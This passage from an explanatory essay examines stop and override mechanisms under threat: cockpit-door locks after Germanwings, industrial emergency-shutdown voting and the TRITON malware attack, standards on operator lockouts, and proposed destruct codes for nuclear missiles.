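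A lock that checked entitlement would need a rule for who was entitled to enter, and that rule would be hard to write. The simplest one, always admitting the captain, might have saved everyone on Flight 9525, but it would also admit a captain who was unfit to fly. In March 2012, the captain of a JetBlue flight from New York began to talk incoherently about religion, then left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain who was on board. When the sick captain came back and tried to enter a code, the door stayed shut, and the aircraft landed safely in Texas. EASA cites this as a case in which the manual bolt, a backup to the electric lock, proved useful. In November 2013, a co-pilot was shut out of the cockpit on a LAM flight over Namibia. While the captain was alone inside, the autopilot received three altitude selections that ordered a descent to the ground, and the recorder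 picked up repeated knocking. All 33 people on board died.

A rule favouring the captain would have let the wrong pilot in on the JetBlue flight and kept the right one out on the LAM flight. The pilots in these cases all held genuine credentials but differed in their fitness to fly, which no code or fingerprint can establish.

### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, one of them a qualified pilot, or find an equivalent safeguard. Some airlines had already adopted the two-person rule after September 2001 so that somebody could check who was outside without a pilot leaving the controls. Several kept it after cameras meant it was no longer needed for that purpose.

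The main benefit of requiring two people in the cockpit is that the second person can open the door. The BEA adds that another person's presence may interrupt the narrow, fixed thinking common in people about to kill themselves. But it points to earlier crashes that a second pilot was present for and could not prevent, and a flight attendant is less able to take over the controls than a pilot. The rule also gives more people access to the cockpit, any of whom could be dangerous. EASA's task force found no reported incident of that kind, and recommended keeping the rule and evaluating it after a year. The task force also considered the public's approval, which is a reason to keep the rule but doesn't show that it works.

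In Germany, *Task Force on Airline Safety* (2015), a report organised by the aviation association BDL, concluded that the rule increased safety. The pilots' and flight attendants' unions disagreed and suggested that airlines could abolish it. EASA relaxed its recommendation in 2016, letting each airline decide based on its own risk assessment, and Lufthansa's airlines dropped the rule in 2017.

Secondary barriers protect the cockpit while the main door is open, for instance when a pilot goes to the toilet. According to HSToday, the US regulator now requires them on newly built airliners but not on existing ones. They offer no protection against a pilot who has already shut the door. The BEA concluded that one airline's version, a panel that closes off the area in front of the cockpit, would not have prevented the crash.

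### Why the investigators left the lock alone

The BEA considered three design changes. Two would let a pilot back in against the wishes of the person inside, using either a lock that recognised pilots' fingerprints or a key that a pilot took when leaving. The third would move the reinforced door further back, so that the toilet was inside the protected area and the pilots had less reason to leave it. The BEA rejected all three because they either weakened security or added cost with little or no security benefit. A hijacker can seize a key or force a pilot's finger onto a reader, much as they can force someone to reveal a code. Moving the door avoids this problem but leaves passengers with one fewer toilet.

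The German task force also considered other options, including a "super access code" for the crew and unlocking the door by remote control from the ground. Remote unlocking would keep the final decision from both a hijacker and a suicidal pilot. However, anyone who took over the ground system could open cockpit doors without being on board, perhaps on many aircraft at once. The task force also required every option to leave the final decision on opening the door in the cockpit, as international rules require. That criterion excludes any code that overrides a refusal from inside. A new electronic code would also be useless if someone could still bolt the door by hand. The task force recommended no short-term change to the lock and left structural changes, such as a double door or a toilet in the protected area, for future aircraft.

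There is a reasonable case for this caution. Suppose that letting in a hijacker could kill 3,000 people and keeping out a captain could kill 150. Under the earlier rule for doubtful orders, the door should open over an objection from inside only if the person outside is more than about 95 per cent likely to be legitimate. A pilot with a camera screen can usually estimate that likelihood, unlike a keypad, but the arrangement fails when that pilot is the threat.

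Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reports that the BEA, which investigated the crash, made eleven recommendations about pilots' health, the income pilots lose if they are grounded, and when doctors should break confidentiality. It did not recommend a new cockpit door or a compulsory second person in the cockpit. The co-pilot had seen several doctors in the months before the crash, and one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks earlier, but nobody told the airline or the authorities. Medical rules for pilots generally accept a 1 per cent risk of incapacitation because a second pilot can take over. The BEA argues that this reasoning fails if the second pilot is outside the cockpit, or if the illness leads the ill pilot to crash deliberately. It suggests a target of 0.01 per cent for such disorders, but concedes that this may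 be hard to reach.

### Whether the door has saved more lives than it cost

Defenders of the reinforced door argue that it has prevented hijackings that would have killed more people than have died in crashes where a pilot locked others out of the cockpit. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence. In 2002 the FAA said it could not provide a reasonable estimate of the benefits. Instead, it compared the cost of another attack like that of September 2001, tens of billions of dollars, with the cost of the doors, $107 million to $140 million over ten years. The pilots' union ALPA counts at least 52 hijacking attempts worldwide since then in *Flight Deck Barriers Are Critical for Security*. But the union is campaigning for more barriers, and its count does not show how many attempts failed because of the door. Airports also tightened their screening after 2001, and passengers became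 more willing to fight back.

The crashes of Flight 9525 and the LAM flight killed 183 people, while the attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000. By a rough calculation, the door's expected benefit exceeds its harm if there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that it has prevented one attack on that scale. Counting all 183 deaths against the door probably overstates the harm, because getting back in does not guarantee a rescue. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, the captain returned to the cockpit and tried to pull the aircraft out of its dive while the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, and 217 people died. But the count of 183 could also be too low, because it covers only two crashes and the BEA found that such events are under-reported.

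The door has therefore probably saved more lives than were lost because of it, but this is an argument for the reinforced door rather than for the veto on the emergency code. Without the veto, the door would still stop a hijacker who did not have the code. The veto helps only against a hijacker who has obtained the code, and none of these reports gives a figure for how often that has happened.

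## Emergency shutdown systems in industrial plants

Refineries and chemical plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, computers and valves that shuts the process down when a measurement passes a dangerous limit, even if the person at the controls does not. Its designers have to guard against both failures to shut down and unnecessary shutdowns. Since 2017 they have also known that attackers may target the system itself.

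### How the system stops a plant

In a vessel where a chemical reaction builds up pressure, sensors measure the pressure and a logic solver, a purpose-built computer, compares the readings with a limit that engineers set in advance. If the pressure passes the limit, the logic solver closes the valve that feeds the vessel and may open another to relieve the pressure. Operators can usually start the same sequence with a button. This safety system is separate from the plant's ordinary control system, which continuously adjusts flows and temperatures, so that one fault does not disable both. E&E News, an energy industry news outlet, compares the safety controllers to a household circuit breaker, which trips automatically.

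Engineers program the safety system to close and open valves in the order that a safe shutdown requires. They also tend to choose valves that move to their safe position if they lose power. These choices make a false stop much less harmful, so under the earlier rule for doubtful orders, the plant can reasonably act on weak evidence of danger. A false stop still interrupts production, and restarting carries risks. The 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery happened while workers were restarting a unit.

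A safety system may go unused for years, and a valve can rust in place without anyone noticing, so staff test the system at intervals. If a part develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year and staff test it every T years, it is out of action for about λT/2 of the time on average. With one fault every fifty years and a yearly test, the part has about a 1 in 100 chance of failing when it is needed. Testing twice as often halves that chance.

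### Voting between channels

Designers can do better than one chance in a hundred by using several channels, each with its own sensor, and a rule for how many must trip before the plant stops. Let q be the probability that a channel fails to trip when it should, and p the probability that it trips falsely in, say, a year. Suppose for now that the channels fail independently.

Under a one-out-of-two rule, either channel can stop the plant. A stop fails only if both channels fail, which has probability q², but a false trip in either channel shuts the plant down, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². A two-out-of-two rule requires both channels to agree, so a stop fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)² and a false trip shuts the plant down with probability p². Under a two-out-of-three rule, a stop fails if at least two channels fail. Exactly two fail with probability 3q²(1 − q) and all three with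 probability q³, for a total of 3q² − 2q³. The same reasoning gives 3p² − 2p³ for a false trip. With p and q both at 0.01, the results are as follows:

| Rule | Failed stop | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Two out of two | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

A shutdown system can fail to stop the plant when it should, or stop it when it shouldn't. Adding a second channel can make one of these errors a hundred times rarer, but it doubles the rate of the other. With a third channel, both can be made more than thirty times rarer. Spare copies of a service make it harder to stop, but here the duplicated channels trigger the shutdown. Under a one-out-of-two rule, either channel can do so alone, which makes the plant easier to stop.

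Two out of three is not always the best choice, because its failed-stop probability is three times that of one out of two. Let d be the chance that the plant needs an emergency stop during the year, and let F and W again be the harms of a failed and a false stop. Switching from two out of three to one out of two reduces the expected harm from failed stops by about 0.0002 × dF and increases the expected harm from false stops by about 0.0196 × W. The switch is worthwhile if dF is more than 99 times W. If the plant needs an emergency stop once in ten years, a failed stop must be nearly a thousand times as bad as a false one. That could be true of a vessel of poisonous gas near a town, but it is not true of much other equipment.

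### When an attacker controls a channel

An attacker can violate the independence assumption here too. Suppose the attacker controls one channel and can make it send or withhold a stop signal at will, while the others still fail at random with probability 0.01.

| Rule | Failed stop, if the intruder silences one channel | False stop, if the intruder trips one channel |
|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 0.01 | 1 |
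| Two out of two | 1 | 0.01 |
| Two out of three | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In a two-out-of-two system, both channels must signal a shutdown, so an intruder who controls one can prevent every emergency stop. In a one-out-of-two system, either channel can trigger a shutdown, so the same intruder can stop the plant at any time but cannot prevent an emergency stop. A two-out-of-three system resists both attacks fairly well because the two uncompromised channels can outvote the third, though it then performs no better than a two-channel system.

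Channels often share a weakness, such as the engineering computer that supplies their programs, through which an intruder who can capture one can capture them all. If an attacker has a one in a thousand chance of silencing every channel, a stop fails with probability 0.0011 under one-out-of-two voting and 0.0013 under two-out-of-three voting, so the choice between them hardly matters. Engineers can lower the attacker's chance by adding a stop button wired directly to the valves or by using channels of different makes, though different makes mean more equipment to maintain and more software to update.

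Frequent testing protects a shutdown system less against attackers than against physical deterioration. An intruder can disable a channel the day after a test, or write a program that behaves normally until a shutdown is needed.

### The TRITON attack

In 2017 intruders installed a malicious program, now known as TRITON, on the safety controllers of Petro Rabigh, a refining and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The controllers were Triconex machines made by Schneider Electric. The intruders were in the company's office network by May, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), and reached the controllers from there.

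The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The indictment alleges the intruders designed TRITON to keep the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. The institute did not answer E&E News's requests for comment, and no court has tested the charge.

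Disabling a safety system does not by itself upset a plant that is running properly, as US government analysts pointed out in a report quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017). It becomes dangerous when something else goes wrong, or when the attacker also interferes with the process. Investigators told E&E News that the intruders at Petro Rabigh had also breached the ordinary control system, which may have let them interfere in this way. Julian Gutmanis, who led the investigation according to the outlet's sources, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide and explosions from high pressure and temperature.

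The controllers stopped the plant before any of this could happen. In early June, one controller tripped. Schneider Electric's specialists tested it on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They attributed the trip to a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after a week. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers began an emergency shutdown. The engineers in the control room had noticed nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant.

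According to Idaho National Laboratory, each controller runs its program on redundant processors and checks that their code matches. In August the check failed, and the controllers brought the plant to a safe state. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. E&E News's sources believed that the intruders had not meant to cause a shutdown and wanted to stay hidden until they were ready.

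The episode is good evidence that a plant should stop when its safety controller finds a fault in itself. If Schneider Electric's engineers had designed the controllers to ignore the mismatch and keep running, they would have prevented some false stops, but the intruders might have kept their access for much longer. The episode is weaker evidence that such a check can keep out a determined attacker, because a version of the intruders' program without the bugs might have passed.

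The June shutdown also shows the danger of treating false stops as a mere nuisance. The engineers looked for a broken part, found none that alarmed them, and restarted the plant. Analysts told E&E News that this was a missed opportunity. The intruders then had two more months inside the network. Staff at a plant that trips falsely several times a year have even less reason to suspect an attack, which is another argument for voting rules that keep false stops rare.

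The August shutdown lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, but this looks low. E&E News reports that the company sells more than $9 billion of products a year, or about $25 million a day, so even a partial shutdown of that length would probably have cost far more.

### A key that guards the program

Each controller at Petro Rabigh had a key switch on the front that determined whether anyone could change its program. The switch should have kept TRITON out, but E&E News reports that someone had left some controllers in "program" mode, and the intruders could overwrite only those. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* gives a similar account and adds that it is unclear how many controllers were in that mode. One of them was connected to equipment for sulphur recovery and burner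 management.

Leaving the key in the position that allows program changes is convenient because an engineer can then update the program without walking to the cabinet. Turning it back would hardly have hindered the operators in an emergency, because the switch protects the shutdown instructions from being changed, and nobody needs to change them to carry them out. A cockpit door is different because a returning captain has to get through the same lock that keeps a hijacker out.

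Most of the advice that followed the attack also lets operators in the control room press the stop button without having to prove anything first. This is true of the manufacturer's recommendations that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security passed on, which were to put safety controllers on an isolated network and in locked cabinets, to remove the key and store it securely, and to show an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. The alarm alerts operators to a lapse that is otherwise easy to overlook.

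The FBI also recommends a unidirectional gateway, a device that lets data out of the safety system but nothing in. Head office can then see the pressure in a vessel but cannot send a shutdown command. This matters little in a refinery with staff on site day and night. If a pumping station is unstaffed, somebody would have to drive there to shut it down, unless the owner provided a separate way to send the command.

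Such measures were still needed after the repairs at Petro Rabigh. According to the FBI, the intruders later got back into a file server to learn how the company had responded. Schneider Electric fixed the flaw in a new version of the controller in June 2018, but older versions were still in use in 2022. Industrial equipment often runs for more than twenty years, so plants cannot rely on replacing it quickly.

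### What the standards require

Under the IEC 62443 family of standards, security measures must not disable emergency procedures. To apply this rule, a plant's owner has to decide which functions are essential. The standards give engineering support as an example of a function that some plants may not consider essential, and they allow security measures to interrupt such functions temporarily. An owner can therefore put strict controls on reprogramming without applying them to the emergency stop.

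ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 4-2* (2018), the American edition of one part of the family, sets out the detailed rules for products. It defines four security levels, ranging from protection against casual misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. At every level, a product must be able to identify human users on every interface they can use, and the standard gives push buttons as an example of an interface. Taken literally, this could mean that operators must log in before pressing an emergency button and, from the third level upwards, prove their identity in two ways. The accompanying guidance guards against this reading by stating that identification "should not hamper fast, local emergency actions".

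Requiring two people to approve a dangerous action can also block a stop. ISA asks for two-person approval only at the highest level, for actions that could seriously affect the process, such as changing an important setting. This approval suits changes that can wait ten minutes, but ISA advises designers not to use it when an immediate response is necessary, such as in an emergency shutdown. It is a two-out-of-two rule in the voting table, which makes false orders rare but failed orders more common.

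From the third level up, products must also have a supervisor override, a form of break-glass access that lets an operator exceed their usual permissions for a limited time without logging out and in again. ISA recommends that plants record any use of the override.

The exceptions for emergencies are mostly in guidance, worded with "should", while the security features are in requirements, worded with "shall". Part 4-2 does have a binding clause that requires every component to respect the family's general constraints on essential functions, but Part 4-2 mainly specifies what a product must be *able* to do. A manufacturer can sell a compliant operator station with a lockout that can be turned off, and the plant's staff can still choose the wrong setting.

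NIST applies the same principle to passwords on operators' screens, which must not interfere with emergency action. Its guide relies instead on strict physical security to control who can reach the screen. People are then checked when they enter the building, when a delay does less harm than it would during an emergency.

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency-stop functions, applies to machinery such as presses and conveyors. Its 2015 edition requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other function and operating mode. A single human action must be enough to trigger it, so requiring a password first would violate the standard. The device then stays engaged until somebody resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine. Designers may guard against accidental presses, for instance by placing the button carefully, but they must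 not make it hard to reach.

On modern machines, the signal from the emergency stop button may pass through a programmable controller that an attacker could tamper with. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2023) summarises a separate technical specification on security weaknesses that could leave a machine unable to maintain safe operation.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

European standards bodies are revising the product rules. *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), published by Greece's standards organisation ELOT, is a draft amendment to the European edition of Part 4-2 that modifies the clause on essential functions, among others. According to iTeh Standards' *Security for industrial automation and control systems*, the draft aligns the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and adds acceptance criteria for judging compliance. Clear criteria could help narrow the gap between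 principle and practice, provided that assessors check the emergency exceptions as carefully as the access controls.

Europe's Rail's *SP SEC Support for Essential Functions* (2026), a specification released in April by the EU's rail research partnership, goes further by turning the general principle into requirements for individual components. Under one requirement, security functions must not use up a component's computing resources. The specification suggests testing this by monitoring processor, memory and network use over an extended period, in normal conditions and under stress. The requirement addresses the risk that a virus scan or a burst of encryption leaves the computer too busy to act on a stop command in time, even when no password blocks the operator.

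NIST's guide has changed less. Revision 3 dates from September 2023, and in July 2024 NIST announced possible updates but did not make them official.

### An operator locked out in an emergency

Suppose the pressure in a reactor starts to rise and will reach a dangerous level in eight minutes. The operator returns from checking a pump to find that the screen has locked itself. The company changed its passwords the day before, and the operator types the old one five times, so the station refuses all attempts for fifteen minutes. During that time, the operator cannot see the alarms or close the feed valve from the screen.

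Each setting that led to this lockout has a reasonable purpose. ISA requires products at all four security levels to be able to lock unattended sessions and to refuse access after repeated wrong passwords. An administrator can restore access early, but is probably asleep at that hour.

The lockout is useful mainly against guessing over a network, where an attacker can leave a program running unnoticed. If there are a million equally likely passwords, a program that tries one a second will find the right one in about six days on average. Limiting it to five attempts every fifteen minutes extends that to nearly three years. At the operator's own station, the lockout adds little protection, because even without it a person trying one password every five seconds would need about a month of uninterrupted typing in a room where other people work. That station is also where the lockout can do the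 most harm.

If a system locks accounts after repeated wrong passwords, an attacker who knows only an operator's user name could enter wrong passwords to keep the operator out. ISA warns of this kind of abuse, and its guidance says plants should not use automatic denial of access on operator stations "when immediate operator responses are required in emergency situations". MITRE's *Account Use Policies* (2019), part of a widely used catalogue of attacks and defences, likewise advises owners to consider how lockouts affect equipment that matters for safety.

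Raising the limit from five attempts to ten would not solve the problem, because an operator who is using an old password, or hasn't noticed that caps lock is on, will fail every time. Typing errors alone would rarely use up even five attempts. If an operator under stress mistyped three times in ten, and each attempt were independent, five failures in a row would happen only about once in 400 emergencies.

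A station built according to these standards would treat different actions differently.

| Action | Check on the person |
|---|---|
| Pressing the emergency-stop button | None beyond entry to the room |
| Seeing alarms and shutting the unit down from the screen | Entry to the room; no lockout |
| Changing an important setting | Login, and a second person at the highest security level |
| Reprogramming the safety controller | Login at a separate workstation, and the physical key |

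The signal from the emergency shutdown button should not pass through the operator station, so that the button works even if the screen fails. If the station has a session lock, designers can keep the alarms and the stop command visible above it. The system can record wrong passwords and alert security staff without locking out users in the control room. The staff can then check whether the person typing is an intruder or a colleague making mistakes. The lockout can remain for logins from outside the control room.

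According to the manual for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, owners must configure user accounts so that the system cannot disable them automatically, since this could prevent actions that protect health and safety. Owners must use a separate procedure, coordinated with the personnel department, to remove the accounts of people who leave. Until that happens, a former employee's password still works. ISA also tells designers to consider what happens if a station checks passwords with a central server and the server is down. Facebook's staff lost some of their tools this way in 2021.

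If all this fails, the safety instrumented system should still shut the reactor down when the pressure reaches its limit, without anyone logging in. That makes the locked screen less dangerous, but it doesn't replace the operator, because the automatic system reacts only to dangers its designers foresaw and gave it sensors for. An operator who smells a leak or hears that a colleague is trapped can use the button to stop the plant at once.

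An emergency shutdown button without a password also lets a disgruntled employee shut the plant down. Locked doors and cameras reduce this risk but cannot remove it, since the employee is allowed to be there. Owners can accept the remaining risk because the shutdown sequence brings the plant to a safe state whoever starts it, so the likely result is lost production and a difficult restart.

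## Nuclear missiles that cannot be recalled after launch

The US Air Force tests its Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by firing them with dummy warheads from the California coast into the Pacific. Each test missile carries a device that lets a safety officer destroy it by radio if it veers off course while its engines are burning. The about 400 nuclear-armed Minuteman IIIs that the Air Force keeps ready in silos have no such device. Nobody can recall one after launch, whether the president ordered the launch, a false alarm prompted it or a rogue crew somehow managed it alone. Von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, explains that the Air Force left the device out because the destruct code might leak and an enemy could then use it.

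### How a safety officer destroys a rocket

Each stage of a Minuteman test missile has an explosive charge along its side. On command, the charge splits the casing open, the stage loses thrust, and the missile falls into the sea. Space rockets carry similar equipment. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a safety officer destroyed its boosters by remote command. Frankel (1990) mentions in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that another officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, on its third test.

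*Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011), a presentation by a NASA project manager, describes how an officer's command to end a flight reaches the vehicle. The officer presses a button on a panel, an encoder turns this into a radio message, and an amplifier transmits it to two receivers on the vehicle. Onboard logic also monitors the power supply and the incoming signal, and can end the flight by itself if both fail. That default is acceptable on a test range because a mistaken stop loses one vehicle, while a runaway missile could come down on a town.

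Older receivers offered little protection against forged commands. The standard type responds to a simple sequence of a few tones, which anyone with a suitable transmitter could copy. According to *The Design and Development of the Prototype Enhanced Flight Termination System*, problems with these receivers led to the loss of equipment worth millions of dollars. Engineers developed "high-alphabet" receivers for large launchers and crewed flights. These respond to a pattern of eleven characters, each made of tones. A manual by Orbital, the maker of the Antares rocket, describes one such receiver, which stores a code unique to each vehicle.

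High-alphabet receivers do not use encryption. In most machines this would be a serious weakness, because an eavesdropper could record a genuine command and send it again later. Here the command destroys the only missile that would accept it, so the recording is useless. A one-time stop code like this can be very simple, as long as nobody reveals it beforehand.

The move to encryption followed two accidents rather than an attack. Destruct systems mistakenly ended the flights of a Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft, in March 1999 and a target rocket in November 2001. NASA, the Air Force and others developed a receiver that uses an established cipher, Triple DES. By March 2011 it had been through about 80 ground and flight operations without a failure. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), the current standard for American test ranges,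 no longer has sections on high-alphabet receivers.

Some newer rockets carry a computer that compares the rocket's position with the approved path and automatically ends the flight if the rocket strays. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* reports an Air Force calculation that a human decision takes three and a half seconds longer. The general in charge of the Air Force's launch unit at Cape Canaveral argued in 2017 that software would not make the mistakes a person might. The ranges evidently trust software less than he does, because their standard has an appendix of requirements for it. Automatic termination leaves an attacker no command to forge, but the attacker can still try to deceive the sensors. When the Navy looked into such a system for Trident tests, it listed jammed and falsified satellite-navigation signals among the problems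 to solve.

None of this would help much with a nuclear missile launched in error. A missile fired because of a false alarm follows its programmed path exactly, and nothing on board can detect that the alarm was false, so somebody on the ground has to discover the mistake and send an order. That order would usually come too late for the charges used on test missiles, which work only while the engines burn, about the first five minutes of a half-hour flight.

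### Why Strategic Air Command refused the device

Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, draw on Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* to explain the American decision not to give missiles a recall or self-destruct mechanism. General Thomas Power was an early head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's long-range bombers and ICBMs. He objected that any such mechanism would allow people with inside knowledge to "dud" the weapon. Schlosser writes that the command feared the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight.

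This argument is strong because planners fear losing all the missiles at once. They can make up for scattered mechanical failures by keeping more missiles than they need, but a stolen code that works on every missile could stop them all, however many there are. An enemy who held such a code would also have less reason to fear retaliation, and might therefore attack.

A failed stop could be just as harmful here as a false one, since it could lead to a nuclear war that nobody intended. If the two harms are about equal, then under the earlier rule for doubtful orders, the missile should obey any order that is more likely genuine than not. Power's argument shows that a destruct device would be dangerous, but not that it would be more dangerous than having none.

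The Air Force did accept a way to stop its bombers. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes a 1958 memorandum by the Air Force chief of staff on a procedure called "Fail Safe". Bombers could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a further order. An enemy who jammed that order could therefore have prevented the attack. Missile designers could have copied the rule by making each missile destroy itself unless it received a second order in flight. Jamming the second order would then have destroyed the missiles, whereas the bombers would have flown home and could have tried again.

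In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that, after an accidental or unauthorised launch, the country responsible would immediately make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how the United States would do this.

### Frankel's proposal

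Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a destruct link for nuclear missiles. Early-warning satellites and sensors at the missile fields would detect a launch, and a control centre would check whether anyone had authorised it. If nobody had, the centre would send a destruct code to the missile by satellite and tell the target country what was happening. The president would control both launch and destruction, since only someone entitled to order a launch can say which launches are unauthorised. At lower levels, different people would control each, so a crew that fired a missile without permission could not also prevent its destruction.

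Each missile would store a secret random number, 32 binary digits long, and destroy itself if it received that number. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible numbers. A computer might broadcast them all in seconds, so the missile would accept only a limited number of attempts. With 100 attempts, an enemy would have a 100 / 2³² chance of guessing the number, or about 2 in 100 million. Even if the enemy made 100 guesses at each of 1,000 missiles, the chance of destroying even one would be about 1 in 43,000.

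Somebody could deliberately use up the allowed attempts, as with operator stations that lock after five wrong passwords, and the missile would then reject the genuine order. The target country would hardly want to do that, but the people behind an unauthorised launch might. Frankel's design makes this harder because the missile would receive signals only at certain times and on certain frequencies, which its owners would keep secret and change periodically.

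The transmitter could be modest. Frankel puts it on a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, where it stays above the same point on the Earth, and calculates the power it needs as

P₀ = 100 × kTΔν × 4πR² / (Gσ).

Here kTΔν is the noise in the missile's receiver, and the factor of 100 makes the signal 100 times as strong as that noise. R is the distance to the missile, G measures how tightly the satellite's dish concentrates the signal, and σ is the effective area of the missile's antenna. Frankel allows for 50 different codes, each sent six times, which requires a rate of 160 digits a second and gives noise of 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts. With R at 42,000 kilometres, G at 158 and σ at about 8 square centimetres, the required power is roughly 12 watts. Guessing the code is not the real difficulty, because doubling the code's length would make a correct guess practically impossible and raise the power only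 to 24 watts.

Theft is a more serious threat. Frankel wanted to change the codes regularly, which meant sending each new code from the missile to the control centre without revealing it on the way. The method is a one-time pad, a random key that both ends already hold. Frankel illustrates it with six digits:

| | |
|---|---|
| New code | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Key | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Number sent | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |

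Each digit of the number sent is 1 where the code and the key agree and 0 where they differ. The control centre applies the same rule to the number it receives and its own copy of the key, and gets the code back. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the code, because for every possible code there is a key that would have produced the same number. However, each key is safe to use only once. If a key were reused, a spy who had recorded one message and later obtained its code could work out the key, and then every other code sent with it.

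The codes also have to be stored somewhere. Frankel suggests splitting each one among m centres so that any n of them can reconstruct it, a form of threshold approval. Suppose a spy has a 1 per cent chance of penetrating each of five centres, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being out of contact in a crisis. If the order needs all five parts, the spy almost never succeeds, but the president fails to assemble the code about 41 per cent of the time. If any three parts are enough, the president fails less than 1 per cent of the time and the spy succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. These figures would not hold if one spy had access to several centres.

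Once the order arrives, the simplest response would be for the missile to disarm its warhead. But the target country would still see a missile approaching and might retaliate before it landed. Frankel therefore wanted the other side to be able to observe the destruction. Radar could detect a conventional explosion, though a dishonest government might stage one that left the warhead intact. A very small nuclear explosion high above the Earth would be more convincing, because its X-rays would prove that the warhead had been destroyed. A cruise missile, which flies through the air under power, could turn towards an empty stretch of ocean and climb to where others could see it.

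Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, argue that secure radio has improved enormously since the Cold War. They calculate that a missile could receive an abort order during most of its flight. The main gap comes near the end, when hot, electrically charged gas around the re-entering warhead blocks radio waves. They propose loading the abort codes just before launch to give a spy less time to steal them.

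### The disable code

Frankel proposed a second code that would permanently disable the destruct device, to address the remaining risk that someone could steal the destruct code. The device would stay active in peacetime and in a crisis. If the president made an irreversible decision to go to war, the control centre would send each missile its disable code, before or after launch, so that a stolen destruct code would no longer work.

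This deals with espionage in a war the president has deliberately chosen to fight, and the device still works against a launch by a rogue crew. But it restores the original problem when a launch is authorised by mistake. A president who believes a false alarm will think the decision to retaliate is irreversible. If the centre sends the disable code and the radar turns out to have been wrong, nobody can stop the missiles, because Frankel allows no way to switch the device back on.

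Frankel saw this difficulty and made an exception for launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. In that case the centre would hold back the disable code. The exception preserves the chance to correct a mistake, but it also leaves the missiles vulnerable to a stolen code in the situation where Power feared it most. An enemy with the codes could attack first, wait for the Americans to launch on warning, and destroy their missiles in flight.

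A rough timetable shows how long the missiles would be exposed. Suppose sensors report a launch of Soviet ICBMs, which take 30 minutes to arrive, and the president fires back ten minutes later. For the next 20 minutes, nobody can be certain whether the attack is real. If no warheads explode on schedule, the alarm was false, and the Americans have about ten minutes left to destroy their own missiles. If warheads do explode, the surviving commanders can send the code that disables the destruct device. The device has to work throughout those 20 minutes to be useful against a false alarm, and it stays active longer if the attack kills everyone who could switch it off.

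No arrangement of codes can remove this conflict entirely. As long as the president can still change the order, so can anyone who has stolen the president's codes. Engineers can make theft very difficult, for instance by splitting the codes and loading them late, but the disable code eliminates the risk only by eliminating the ability to recall the missile.

The disable code also needs protection, because an accomplice to an unauthorised launch could use it to make the launch irrevocable. Frankel would keep these codes high in the chain of command even if the power to launch had passed to lower-ranking officers.

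### Objections to a recall

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told Frankel in 1989, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel concedes that nothing can eliminate the risk of espionage, but says the disable code comes closest to that assurance.

A better reply is that Bundy's standard would also rule out the existing missiles, because nobody can tell the president that there is no risk of a mistaken launch. Let e be the yearly chance that an enemy steals and uses the codes, and m the yearly chance of a mistaken or unauthorised launch that a recall would have stopped. If the two disasters are about equally bad, the device is worth having when m is greater than e. There are no good public figures for either, but m is not negligible. Von Hippel quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who reported that American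 warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alert in the two most frightening false alarms, when the rules allowed three. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system detected sunlight reflected off clouds and reported it as an American attack. Allen and Levin credit Stanislav Petrov, the officer who dismissed that report, with preventing a nuclear war.

Submarines also weaken the case against the device. The United States now has about 1,000 warheads at sea (von Hippel 2024, *The Author Responds*). If only silo missiles carried the device, an enemy with every destruct code would still face devastating retaliation from submarines. Silo missiles are also the ones a president is under most pressure to launch on warning of an attack, because an enemy knows where they are and might destroy them. In the early years of the missile force, when Power ran Strategic Air Command, the United States had much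 less submarine backup.

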